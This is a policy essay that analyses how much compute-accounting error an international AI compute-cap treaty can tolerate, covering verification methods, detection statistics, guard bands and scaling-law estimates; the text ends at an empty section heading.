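# How much compute-counting error can an AI treaty cap tolerate?

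## What a compute cap limits and how its accounts can be wrong

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the computing power that states, and the companies under their jurisdiction, may use for artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but proposals have circulated for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offered a template whose main provision banned developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals for international AI agreements, which largely rely on controlling the hardware. Inspectors can check compliance with a cap only to a limited accuracy. If they can rule out a violation of more than 10 percent but nothing smaller, a state can exceed the cap by 10 percent undetected. The undetected excess, *e*, is that surplus as a fraction of the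 cap, so *e* = 0.1 means 10 percent over the cap and *e* = 1 means twice the cap.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has traveled; a chip's FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Because chips differ in speed, treaty drafters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100 working in 16-bit numbers, 990 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15.

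The drafters are worried about what AI models can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model performs well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but use compute because it is available as a proxy. A developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it, and Heim and Koessler point out that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, good enough to pick out models for closer scrutiny but too crude to determine what should happen to them.

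Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an alternative to a cap based on compute alone, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. His common limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a closer measure of what a model can do than compute is. But inspectors could measure it only after a model was at least partly trained, and only with access to that model, which a rival state has strong reasons to refuse.

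### Three quantities a treaty can cap

The most familiar cap applies to a single training run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, have written a full treaty text with this kind of cap. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, but a developer who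 crosses it may continue training and takes on duties to give notice, test the model and secure it.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an error of *e* = 0.1 lets a state train a model on 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and pass inspection. It is harder to decide where one training run ends and another begins. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of R1. A state could violate a treaty in the same way, by dividing the work into runs that each stay within the cap but together far exceed it.

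A treaty could instead cap all the computing a state or company does over a period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies. Each company would log its GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), convert them to H100-equivalents and disclose, perhaps every two weeks, what share went into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Under a cap on total compute, an error is more dangerous than its percentage suggests, because a violator can use all the uncounted compute for one project. A yearly cap of 10^26 FLOP, checked to 10 percent, leaves 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for. That is enough for ten runs of the size at which the MIRI draft sets its ban, or one run ten times as large.

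The remaining option is to cap the chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on chip production. In the Mint opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue for a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. A cap on chips limits how fast a state can compute, so any chips that inspectors miss keep adding compute for as long as they work. Suppose a state may own 100,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 1 percent of them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, the 1,000 missed chips would reach that total in about 12 days. A chip count that is accurate to 1 percent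 may therefore be far from accurate enough.

### One declared run through the accounts

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check the use of known chips, a procedure it calls compute accounting. The operator of a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. Inspectors test entries, for instance by re-running short segments of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust and comparing the results. They then subtract the compute for declared and verified uses from the total the site could have performed. The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a violation.

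For example, a hypothetical site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has 720,000 chip-hours to account for over 30 days. The operator declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the MIRI ban but large enough to need approval. Chips fall well short of their rated speed in practice, and the operator declares that these ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. At that rate, the run would have taken about 561,000 chip-hours. Answering users' queries with older models took another 120,000, and the operator reports the remaining 39,000 or so as idle. Even if the chips had secretly worked on the run during those hours at the same 40 percent, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still below the cap, so the site is compliant on paper.

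However, the declaration may be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for cloud providers, in which compute equals peak speed times utilization (the fraction of peak speed achieved) times active seconds times number of chips. If any one factor is off by some percentage, the total is off by the same percentage. If the chips actually ran at 50 percent of their peak speed, the same 561,000 chip-hours produced 10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than declared. Checking the total against billed chip-hours, as the same paper recommends, would not expose this error, because the number of chip-hours would still match. The check would also miss falsely labeled hours. If the hours declared as idle or as spent on users' queries had all gone into training, the run would have ended at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap.

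Number formats can cause a larger error. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit, so an operator who declares 16-bit but uses 8-bit can perform about twice the declared operations in the same number of chip-hours. Scher and colleagues define FLOP as the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. That definition settles which figure applies legally, but inspectors still have to find out which format the chips used.

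The check is also imprecise in two ways that need different remedies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes them for a meter on a data center's power supply. The first is noise, the random measurement error in every reading, which averages out the longer inspectors watch. The second is ambiguity, a range of true values that all fit one reading. It arises because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw exactly the same power as many efficient ones, and further readings would not narrow the range. A treaty that quotes its meters' precision and ignores ambiguity will overstate how accurately inspectors can measure compute.

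Finally, the comparison covers only declared chips. A hundred more H100-equivalents in another building, running at the same 40 percent utilization for the same month, would add about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap, and monitoring the declared site would not detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for such hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

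### Operations required and operations executed

Even an honest operator with perfect instruments can report either of two numbers for the same training run. One is the number of operations the training algorithm requires. The other is the number the chips execute, which is usually higher.

Much of the gap comes from a memory-saving technique called activation recomputation. During training, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, which produces many intermediate results. A backward pass then uses those results to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) treats the technique as a requirement for reasonably large models under one common way of splitting a model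 across chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25.

An inspector who finds that surplus of 0.5 × 10^25 could explain it in two ways. The chips may have repeated their own work (recomputation), which doesn't make the model more capable. Or the operator may have trained something else with five times the compute that the MIRI draft allows for any run, and falsely claimed that the surplus was recomputation.

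The size of the surplus helps to tell them apart. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a complete step takes three times as many. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass once, which raises the count by a third, to 1.33 × 10^25. The example's factor of 1.5 is more than one full repeat can explain, and an inspector should ask about the rest. Many developers recompute much less. The same paper describes a selective version that repeats only part of the attention calculation, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. By the paper's formulas, this adds about 5 percent to the count when the text's length in tokens equals the width of the model's layers, and more for longer texts. *NSP* (2026) also notes that when texts are long, recomputing attention takes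 much more compute than recomputing most other parts.

The allowance for recomputation could be 5 percent or 33 percent, and inspectors need access to the developer's code to see how the model was trained and choose the right figure. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures such code would be among the most sensitive information a government holds.

Experts disagree about which number to use. Heim and Koessler recommend the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which leaves recomputation out. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers hide large parts of their work, and they want to count all the computation the hardware carried out. Heim and Koessler add that the details hardly matter, since the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is a fair point for a reporting threshold, because a developer who falls just under it this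 year will be far over it the next. It fails for a treaty that freezes the limit, because developers would stay just below the cap for years, and a dispute over a third of the count would put a third of the permitted compute in question.

A treaty would probably do better to cap executed operations, because these use power and chip-hours. The MIRI draft also suggests this by referring to operations "done". The disadvantage is that honest developers who recompute all activations could use only three quarters of their allowance for useful training.

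### What the operations buy

Whether any of these errors matters depends on how much the extra operations improve a model. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experimental results, relate the compute used in training to the model's loss, the error in its predictions. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, loss falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. If the jumps are real, a small excess of compute near one could improve an ability more than the smooth loss curve suggests.

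Better algorithms also raise capability. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying a run's compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP with next year's methods would match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with this year's, so a fixed cap in plain FLOP allows more capability each year even if inspectors count perfectly. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

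At the same estimated threefold gain each year, an undetected excess of 10 percent is equivalent to roughly one month of algorithmic progress, 30 percent to about three months, and a factor of two to between seven and eight months. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish "tolerable error margins" for compute accounts, but they don't propose a number. Would an error of 10 percent, 30 percent, or even a factor of two be acceptable in a treaty between rivals?

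## From a capability gain that matters to a permitted error

The tolerable error depends on how much capability extra compute adds and how much extra capability the other side would regard as a threat. No published study appears to derive a compute cap's tolerance from these two quantities, but the algebra is short. Let *k*, the capability sensitivity, be the capability a developer gains by doubling its compute. Let *D* be the smallest capability advantage that the treaty parties judge would change their security. A counting error is tolerable if the largest amount of excess compute it could hide would give a violator an advantage smaller than *D*.

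### The tolerance formula

Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same amount, *k*, to a model's score on some test. A state that uses 1 + *e* times the cap is log₂(1 + *e*) doublings ahead of a state exactly at the cap. Its advantage is therefore

*k* log₂(1 + *e*).

Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *e* gives the tolerable error:

*e* = 2^(*D*/*k*) − 1.

Exceeding the cap by 5 percent amounts to 0.07 of a doubling, by 10 percent to 0.14, and by 30 percent to 0.38. A 10 percent excess therefore yields only about a seventh of the capability gain from a doubling.

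Suppose each doubling of compute adds 10 points on a test. Exceeding the cap by 10 percent would then add 1.4 points, and exceeding it by 30 percent would add 3.8. If the parties would worry about a gap of 5 points, they could tolerate an excess of up to 41 percent. If a single point worried them, they could tolerate only 7 percent. If they would worry only once the gap reached 20 points, they could tolerate a state using almost four times the cap.

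The formula depends only on the ratio *D*/*k*, so the parties could leave test scores out and ask what share of a doubling would trouble them. They would still need some idea of *k* to answer sensibly, and a mistake in *k* would make the tolerance wrong too. With *D* at 5 points, the tolerable error falls from 41 percent to 19 percent if a doubling really adds 20 points, and rises to 100 percent if it adds only 5. Researchers estimate *k* from scaling experiments and comparisons of released models, and cautious drafters would use the highest credible value.

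The formula covers how good a model is, but not how many copies of it a state can run. Under a cap on chips, 10 percent more chips can run about 10 percent more copies. A government that worries mainly about the size of a rival's AI workforce therefore can't rely on the logarithm to reduce the effect of a counting error.

### The same advantage in days

Governments may find a lead in time easier to judge than a lead in points. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes this approach in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development, and asks how long each would have to act if the other secretly moved ahead. Converting an excess of compute into a lead in time requires only a growth rate. If the compute in the largest training runs grows *g*-fold each year, a state at the cap trails one that exceeds it by

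ln(1 + *e*) / ln(*g*) years.

Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year. If it is slightly faster, at fivefold a year (*g* = 5), a violator who exceeds the cap by 10 percent gets 22 days ahead. Exceeding it by 30 percent puts the violator 60 days ahead, and using twice the cap puts it 157 days ahead.

If a treaty freezes compute, honest states can improve only through better algorithms. At the estimated threefold gain each year (*g* = 3), these leads lengthen to 32, 87 and 230 days. The comparison with *g* = 5 understates the difference a freeze makes, because *g* = 5 counts only growth in compute. In an unrestrained race, algorithms would improve too, *g* would be about 15, and twice the cap would give a lead of only 93 days. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on algorithm research cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, twice the cap would give a lead of about 20 months, and a 10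 percent excess would give nearly three months.

So the lead from the same error lasts longer once a treaty slows everyone down. In a complete standstill, even a 1 percent lead would last indefinitely. But a stricter treaty does not necessarily need ever more precise compute counts, because the capability advantage is still *k* log₂(1 + *e*), and the advantage from a 1 percent lead is of little use however long it lasts. An excess is dangerous if it gives the violator an advantage of at least *D* and the violator has time to exploit it before the other side responds.

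Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much time that might be. In its illustrative calibration, cooperation holds only while a country has at least 6.89 months to act on a secret advance. With less time, deterring a breach takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the parties. Between two equally capable countries, cooperation holds only if a violator would need a lead of at least that length to gain a decisive advantage. A lead of 6.89 months corresponds to an excess of 88 percent at *g* = 3, and 122 percent at the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. Errors of 10 or 30 percent would be well below both figures.

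The comparison is loose, though. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The violator in the model also abandons the pause and resumes development, whereas a state that hides a constant percentage stays close to the cap.

In the model, a tolerance can also go out of date, because the two countries keep installing chips during the pause and their compute doubles every six months. The time the lagging country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, although the capability gap has not changed. The same growth undermines any tolerance stated as a share of installed compute. After two years, a state has 16 times as much compute, so an unverified 1 percent of the new total equals 16 percent of the original stock.

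A yearly cap on a state's research compute raises another problem, because the gains from exceeding it accumulate. Gan assumes that, at a given level of capability, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. A 10 percent excess would then speed research up by 4.9 percent, or about 18 extra days of progress a year. A 30 percent excess would add 51 days, and doubling the compute would add 151. After five years, the state with the 10 percent excess would be about three months ahead, not counting the help that better AI gives to further research. An error that is harmless in a single training run may therefore be too large for a yearly research cap that lasts a decade.

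### How accurate the instruments must be

To rule out a 10 percent excess, inspectors need instruments that are much more accurate than 10 percent. Suppose their measurements have only random errors, whose typical size, the standard error, is *s*. If they raised an alarm whenever a reading exceeded the cap, an honest state that used its full allowance would set one off half the time. The international committee that writes guidance on measurement notes that such a rule can be wrong in up to 50 percent of cases near any limit (JCGM 2012).

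Inspectors therefore set the alarm level above the cap. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap of 1.645 standard errors limits false alarms to 5 percent. But a violator whose true compute was exactly at the alarm level would still escape half the time. Inspectors would catch it 95 percent of the time only if its true compute were another 1.645 standard errors higher. The smallest excess they can reliably detect is the sum of the two gaps, 3.29 standard errors.

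Lloyd Currie, a chemist, published this rule in 1968, and NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an article by the US standards institute, traces its spread into regulations and international standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once applied the same factor to nuclear material, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

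Errors in compute accounts are mostly percentages that multiply, so it is convenient to apply the rule to logarithms. The largest permissible standard error is then

*s* = ln(1 + *e*) / 3.29.

This comes to about 3 percent for a tolerance of 10 percent, about 8 percent for a tolerance of 30 percent, and about 21 percent for a tolerance of a factor of two.

| Undetected excess | Doublings of compute | Lead at *g* = 5 | Lead at *g* = 3 | Largest standard error |
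|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 11 days | 16 days | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 22 days | 32 days | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.38 | 60 days | 87 days | 8.0% |
| Factor of two | 1 | 157 days | 230 days | 21% |

The factor of 3.29 is the sum of two numbers from the normal distribution, one set by the false-alarm rate and the other by the chance of detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a study of how organizations can keep people able to catch errors as automation spreads, uses the same sum and gets 2.93 for 90 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms. With that factor, a 10 percent tolerance would permit a standard error of 3.3 percent.

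Inspectors with many sites to check under a treaty would probably want fewer false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent, they would raise about ten in every round of checking 200 compliant data centers. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a design for spacecraft that would inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, sets the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent and the chance of detecting a single warhead at 90 percent. Those choices give a factor of about 4.4, so a 10 percent compute tolerance would require a standard error of 2.2 percent. Lyman, by contrast, argues that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, occasional false alarms became acceptable in exchange for a better chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material.

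Part of this dispute disappears if an alarm leads to a second look rather than an accusation. In the satellite design, an inspector craft moves closer to a suspect object or gives it a higher dose of radiation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list comparable steps for data centers. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspect site more intensively than would be practical everywhere, and in an extreme case demand that the operator switch off its chips until the investigation ends. A sensitive first check would catch more violators, and the follow-up would clear most of the honest states that the first check flagged.

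Inspectors may also compare two uncertain numbers, as they do in compute accounting when they check declared work against a site's capacity. If both figures have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, and the multiplier rises from 3.29 to 4.65. NIST gives that value for measurements in which the analyst must measure both the background and the signal. A 10 percent tolerance would then require a standard error of 2 percent in each figure.

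Drafters would have to write these choices into the treaty. Currie compared eight definitions of "detection limit" then in use and found that the limits they gave for one simple measurement differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. A clause that required inspectors to "detect a 10 percent excess" without specifying the two error rates would leave almost as much room for argument.

Inspectors can reduce noise by averaging more readings. If each reading has a standard error of 10 percent, they would need 12 independent readings to reach the accuracy that a 10 percent tolerance requires. If each reading took a month, a violator would have a year to finish its training run. Averaging therefore helps only if inspectors can collect enough readings before the violator uses its excess compute.

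Ambiguity in a reading does not shrink in this way. In the test that Kimpson and colleagues analyze, inspectors raise an alarm only if a site draws more power than any honest run of the declared work could use. A violator can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work. Ambiguity therefore uses up part of the tolerance and leaves less for noise. If the tolerance is 30 percent and the ambiguity 15 percent, noise may add only a further 13 percent, and the permissible standard error falls from 8 percent to 3.7 percent. Once the ambiguity is as large as *e*, no meter is precise enough.

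### If capability rises in a step

All of this assumes a smooth curve, on which slightly more compute gives slightly more capability. Baker and colleagues support that assumption in a note on definitions. They decline to say exactly how many chips count as large-scale, because a precise number might suggest that something special happens at that number. They write that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and that small differences in training compute tend to go with small differences in performance, all else being equal. They are describing a general tendency and do not offer it as evidence that a small violation is safe.

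In a post explaining the limits in its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other system with a notable dangerous capability. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which means little until someone links it to what the model can do in the world. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. The institute accepts that solid predictions might become possible after a halt stops that progress.

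The two positions are compatible. Baker and colleagues describe how steeply performance rises, while the institute asks what level of performance is dangerous. Even a smooth rise can take a model past a point where its use changes, for example by making it able to do AI research without human help. A state whose model is just below that point would gain a great deal from slightly exceeding the cap.

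Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the dangerous level, unknown to the drafters, is 20 percent higher, at 1.2 × 10^24. Parties who worried about half a doubling of compute would have used the smooth formula and accepted an error of up to 41 percent, which is enough for a violator to pass the dangerous level. The true tolerance is just under 20 percent, which requires a standard error of 5.5 percent or less. Inspectors with a standard error of 8 percent, low enough for a 30 percent tolerance, would catch a 20 percent violation about 74 percent of the time. With a standard error of 21 percent, they would catch it only 22 percent of the time.

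If better instruments are not available, the parties can lower the cap. The distance between the cap and the level they regard as dangerous is then a guard band, JCGM's term for the gap between the limit that matters and the stricter limit that an inspector applies to the measured value. To tolerate a 30 percent error in the example, the parties would have to lower the cap to 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, because 1.3 times that is about 1.2 × 10^24. To tolerate an error of a factor of two, they would have to lower it to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

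The guard band reduces the capability permitted to honest states by lowering the cap 0.12 of a doubling in the 30 percent case and 0.74 of a doubling in the factor-of-two case. If algorithms improve threefold a year, these states would need about 27 days of progress to make up the smaller loss and 170 days to make up the larger. A guard band for a 30 percent error therefore gives up fairly little, while one for a factor-of-two error removes two fifths of everyone's allowance.

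JCGM also describes a guard band on the other side of a limit, using speeding tickets as an example. If a radar's standard error is 2 percent and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9 percent sure of an offense should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. A compute treaty needs both kinds of guard band. The alarm level has to be above the cap, so that inspectors rarely accuse an honest state. The cap has to be far enough below the dangerous level that a violator who doesn't trigger the alarm still stays below that level.

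This arithmetic works only if the parties know roughly where the danger begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes they do not, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It therefore sets its limit of 10^24 FLOP well below the compute of models it believes are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

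The gap to R1 amounts to a guard band of at least a factor of four. A state that trained at twice the limit would use at most half of R1's compute, so with the algorithms of R1's time, this cap could tolerate a factor-of-two error. The guard band would be wider if it extended to the largest existing models, but the institute thinks that current frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities.

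Better algorithms also shrink the band, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match today's R1 after about 15 months, and a run at twice the limit will match it in under eight. The institute imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years and believes the recent trend is much faster than threefold, so the whole fourfold margin could be gone before the first inspection. The parties would then have to lower the cap again or rely on the research restrictions to preserve the remaining distance to a dangerous system.

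No cap can work if the dangerous level of compute is low enough. A commenter on the institute's post thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 running at full speed could perform that many operations in 28 hours. The commenter concludes that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit.

### Who decides how much is too much

Engineers can measure *s* and estimate *k*, but *D* is a judgment about security. Baker and colleagues say of technical rules in general that even if inspectors can verify that a state trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, someone must still analyze separately whether that number addresses the danger. JCGM likewise treats the choice of limits, even for factory products, as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake.

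The judgment depends on what a government fears. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone who worries about job losses might want to stop every advance beyond the present frontier, since even marginal improvements could have a large effect. For a government with that worry, *D* and the tolerable error are both close to zero. The institute mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes lies some distance beyond today's best models. A government with that aim can accept a larger error, provided the cap is low enough.

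These judgments can differ widely in existing work on AI treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, assumes that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips for a year. If those chips were H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that year, more than 100 times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a training run. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so a 10 percent error in the accounts, which is 0.14 of a doubling, is very small by comparison.

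Accurate counting still matters. Uncertainty about where to put the cap affects both sides alike, but once the parties have settled on a cap, each will compare itself with a rival under the same cap, and even a modest excess decides which of two equal rivals is ahead.

The choice also determines how many chips inspectors have to examine. Baker uses a deliberately high estimate of 2.5 billion chips worldwide that a violator could use. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation involving 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine a random sample of 58,000 chips a year. For a violation involving 10,000 chips, the sample rises to 580,000. If a party insists on a *D* that corresponds to a tenth as much hardware, inspectors therefore have to examine ten times as many chips.

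Even for nuclear weapons, where a bomb needs a certain minimum of material, physics does not settle how much inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA sets an official "significant quantity" for each material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut to about an eighth. AI has no counterpart to a critical mass, so a dispute over *D* would be harder to resolve by calculation.

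The two sides of a treaty may also need different values of *D*. In one variant of Gan's model, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. A country with a long lead and more chips could overlook an excess that would alarm a country with an equal rival. Both sides share one cap and one set of inspectors, so the tolerance has to suit the more anxious party. That party may not want to disclose its *D*, because its rival would learn how large an excess it could get away with.

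### One budget for every error

A tolerance of 30 percent must cover all sources of error combined. Meters, disputed definitions and undeclared chips cannot each be allowed 30 percent, because a violator can exploit all of them at once and use the extra compute in a single training run. The international standard *Statistical methods*, which covers checks against specified limits, requires the stated uncertainty to account for every source of variation, including sampling.

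Suppose the parties set *e* at 0.3. Searches for undeclared chips could miss anything under 10 percent, and an unresolved dispute over recomputation could conceal another 5 percent. Together these allow an excess of 15.5 percent (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). That leaves about 12.6 percent for meter error (1.30 / 1.155 ≈ 1.126), so the meters can have a standard error of at most 3.6 percent, less than half of the 8 percent that the table allows. If the estimates of chip speed, utilization and running time contribute equally to that error, each can have a standard error of only about 2 percent.

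Independent random errors partly cancel, but ambiguities add up in full because the operator controls them and can push them all in the same direction. The clearest case is the recomputation allowance, which could be set at 5 or 33 percent. Unless inspectors can see the developer's code, that choice leaves 27 percent of the count in doubt, which uses up nearly the whole error budget. Access to the code would improve accuracy here more than a better power meter would.

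The parties also have to apply the budget to a state's total as well as to each site. Suppose inspectors can measure each of 16 equal-sized data centers with a standard error of 8 percent. At any one site, they can reliably detect only an excess of about 30 percent or more. If the errors are independent, the sum of the 16 readings has a standard error of 2 percent, and inspectors can detect an excess of about 7 percent in the total. Adding more sites would not reduce a bias that all the meters share.

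Some evidence, such as a whistleblower's hint or an anomaly with a possible innocent explanation, will not fit into a sum. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could respond to ambiguous findings with a partial penalty, or with some probability of a full one. Otherwise a state could commit several ambiguous violations that together amount to a significant one, with none justifying a response alone.

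The items in the budget must also be measured against the same base. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error, especially if inspectors rely on approximate methods such as power sensors. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents, nearly all in legitimate use, and the cap is 10^24 FLOP per training run. About 100 hidden H100-equivalents can add a tenth of that cap in a month, so inspectors who wanted to rule out a 10 percent excess by counting chips would have to account for the whole stock to within 0.01 percent.

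## Scaling experiments: what slightly more compute buys

The tolerance formula requires a value for *k*, the capability added by doubling compute. Researchers can measure *k* by training a series of models with the same method and varying only the compute, so any improvement in the larger runs comes from the extra compute. The earliest such experiments on language models measured loss.

### Two laws for prediction loss

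Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the word fragments into which models split text. They found that when a developer divides compute well between the size of the model and the amount of text, loss *L* falls as a power of compute *C*:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050).

Using 10 percent more compute multiplies the loss by 1.1^(−0.050), which lowers it by 0.48 percent. Doubling compute lowers it by 3.4 percent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending but expected it to flatten before loss reached zero.

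Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A run takes about 6*ND* operations, so the formula gives the best way to split any compute budget *C* between parameters and tokens. With that split, the loss in excess of 1.69 falls as *C*^(−0.154).

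At 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft sets its ban, the formula recommends about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. It predicts a loss of 1.91, only 0.22 above the floor. Doubling compute removes a tenth of that 0.22, so the total loss falls by just over 1 percent.

| Extra compute | Fall in loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Fall in loss at 10^24 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues | Fall in the part above the floor, Hoffmann and colleagues |
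|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48% | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 0.46% | 3.9% |
| Factor of two | 3.4% | 1.2% | 10% |

A violator could get most of this gain without redesigning its model. Training a model of the same size on twice as much text would reduce loss by 1.1 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

The tolerance formula gives every doubling of compute the same value. That is nearly true between the cap and twice the cap, but not over a wide range. According to the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, doubling compute from 10^24 FLOP lowers loss by 0.022, while doubling it from 10^26 FLOP lowers loss by half as much. A higher cap could therefore tolerate a larger percentage error for the same change in loss.

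The two papers also disagreed about how to use extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to train a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues traced that advice to a flaw in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for the same length and taken the results for shorter training from partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. When Hoffmann and colleagues planned each run for its actual length, they found it best to increase model size and text in equal proportion.

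Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that developers now train smaller models for longer than the 2022 formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The formula's precision is also in doubt. The 2022 paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that excludes the 0.49 and 0.50 it obtained by two other methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the reported confidence intervals. The 2022 runs also made less than one full pass through the training text, so the curve may flatten sooner when developers run short of good text.

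### From loss to useful ability

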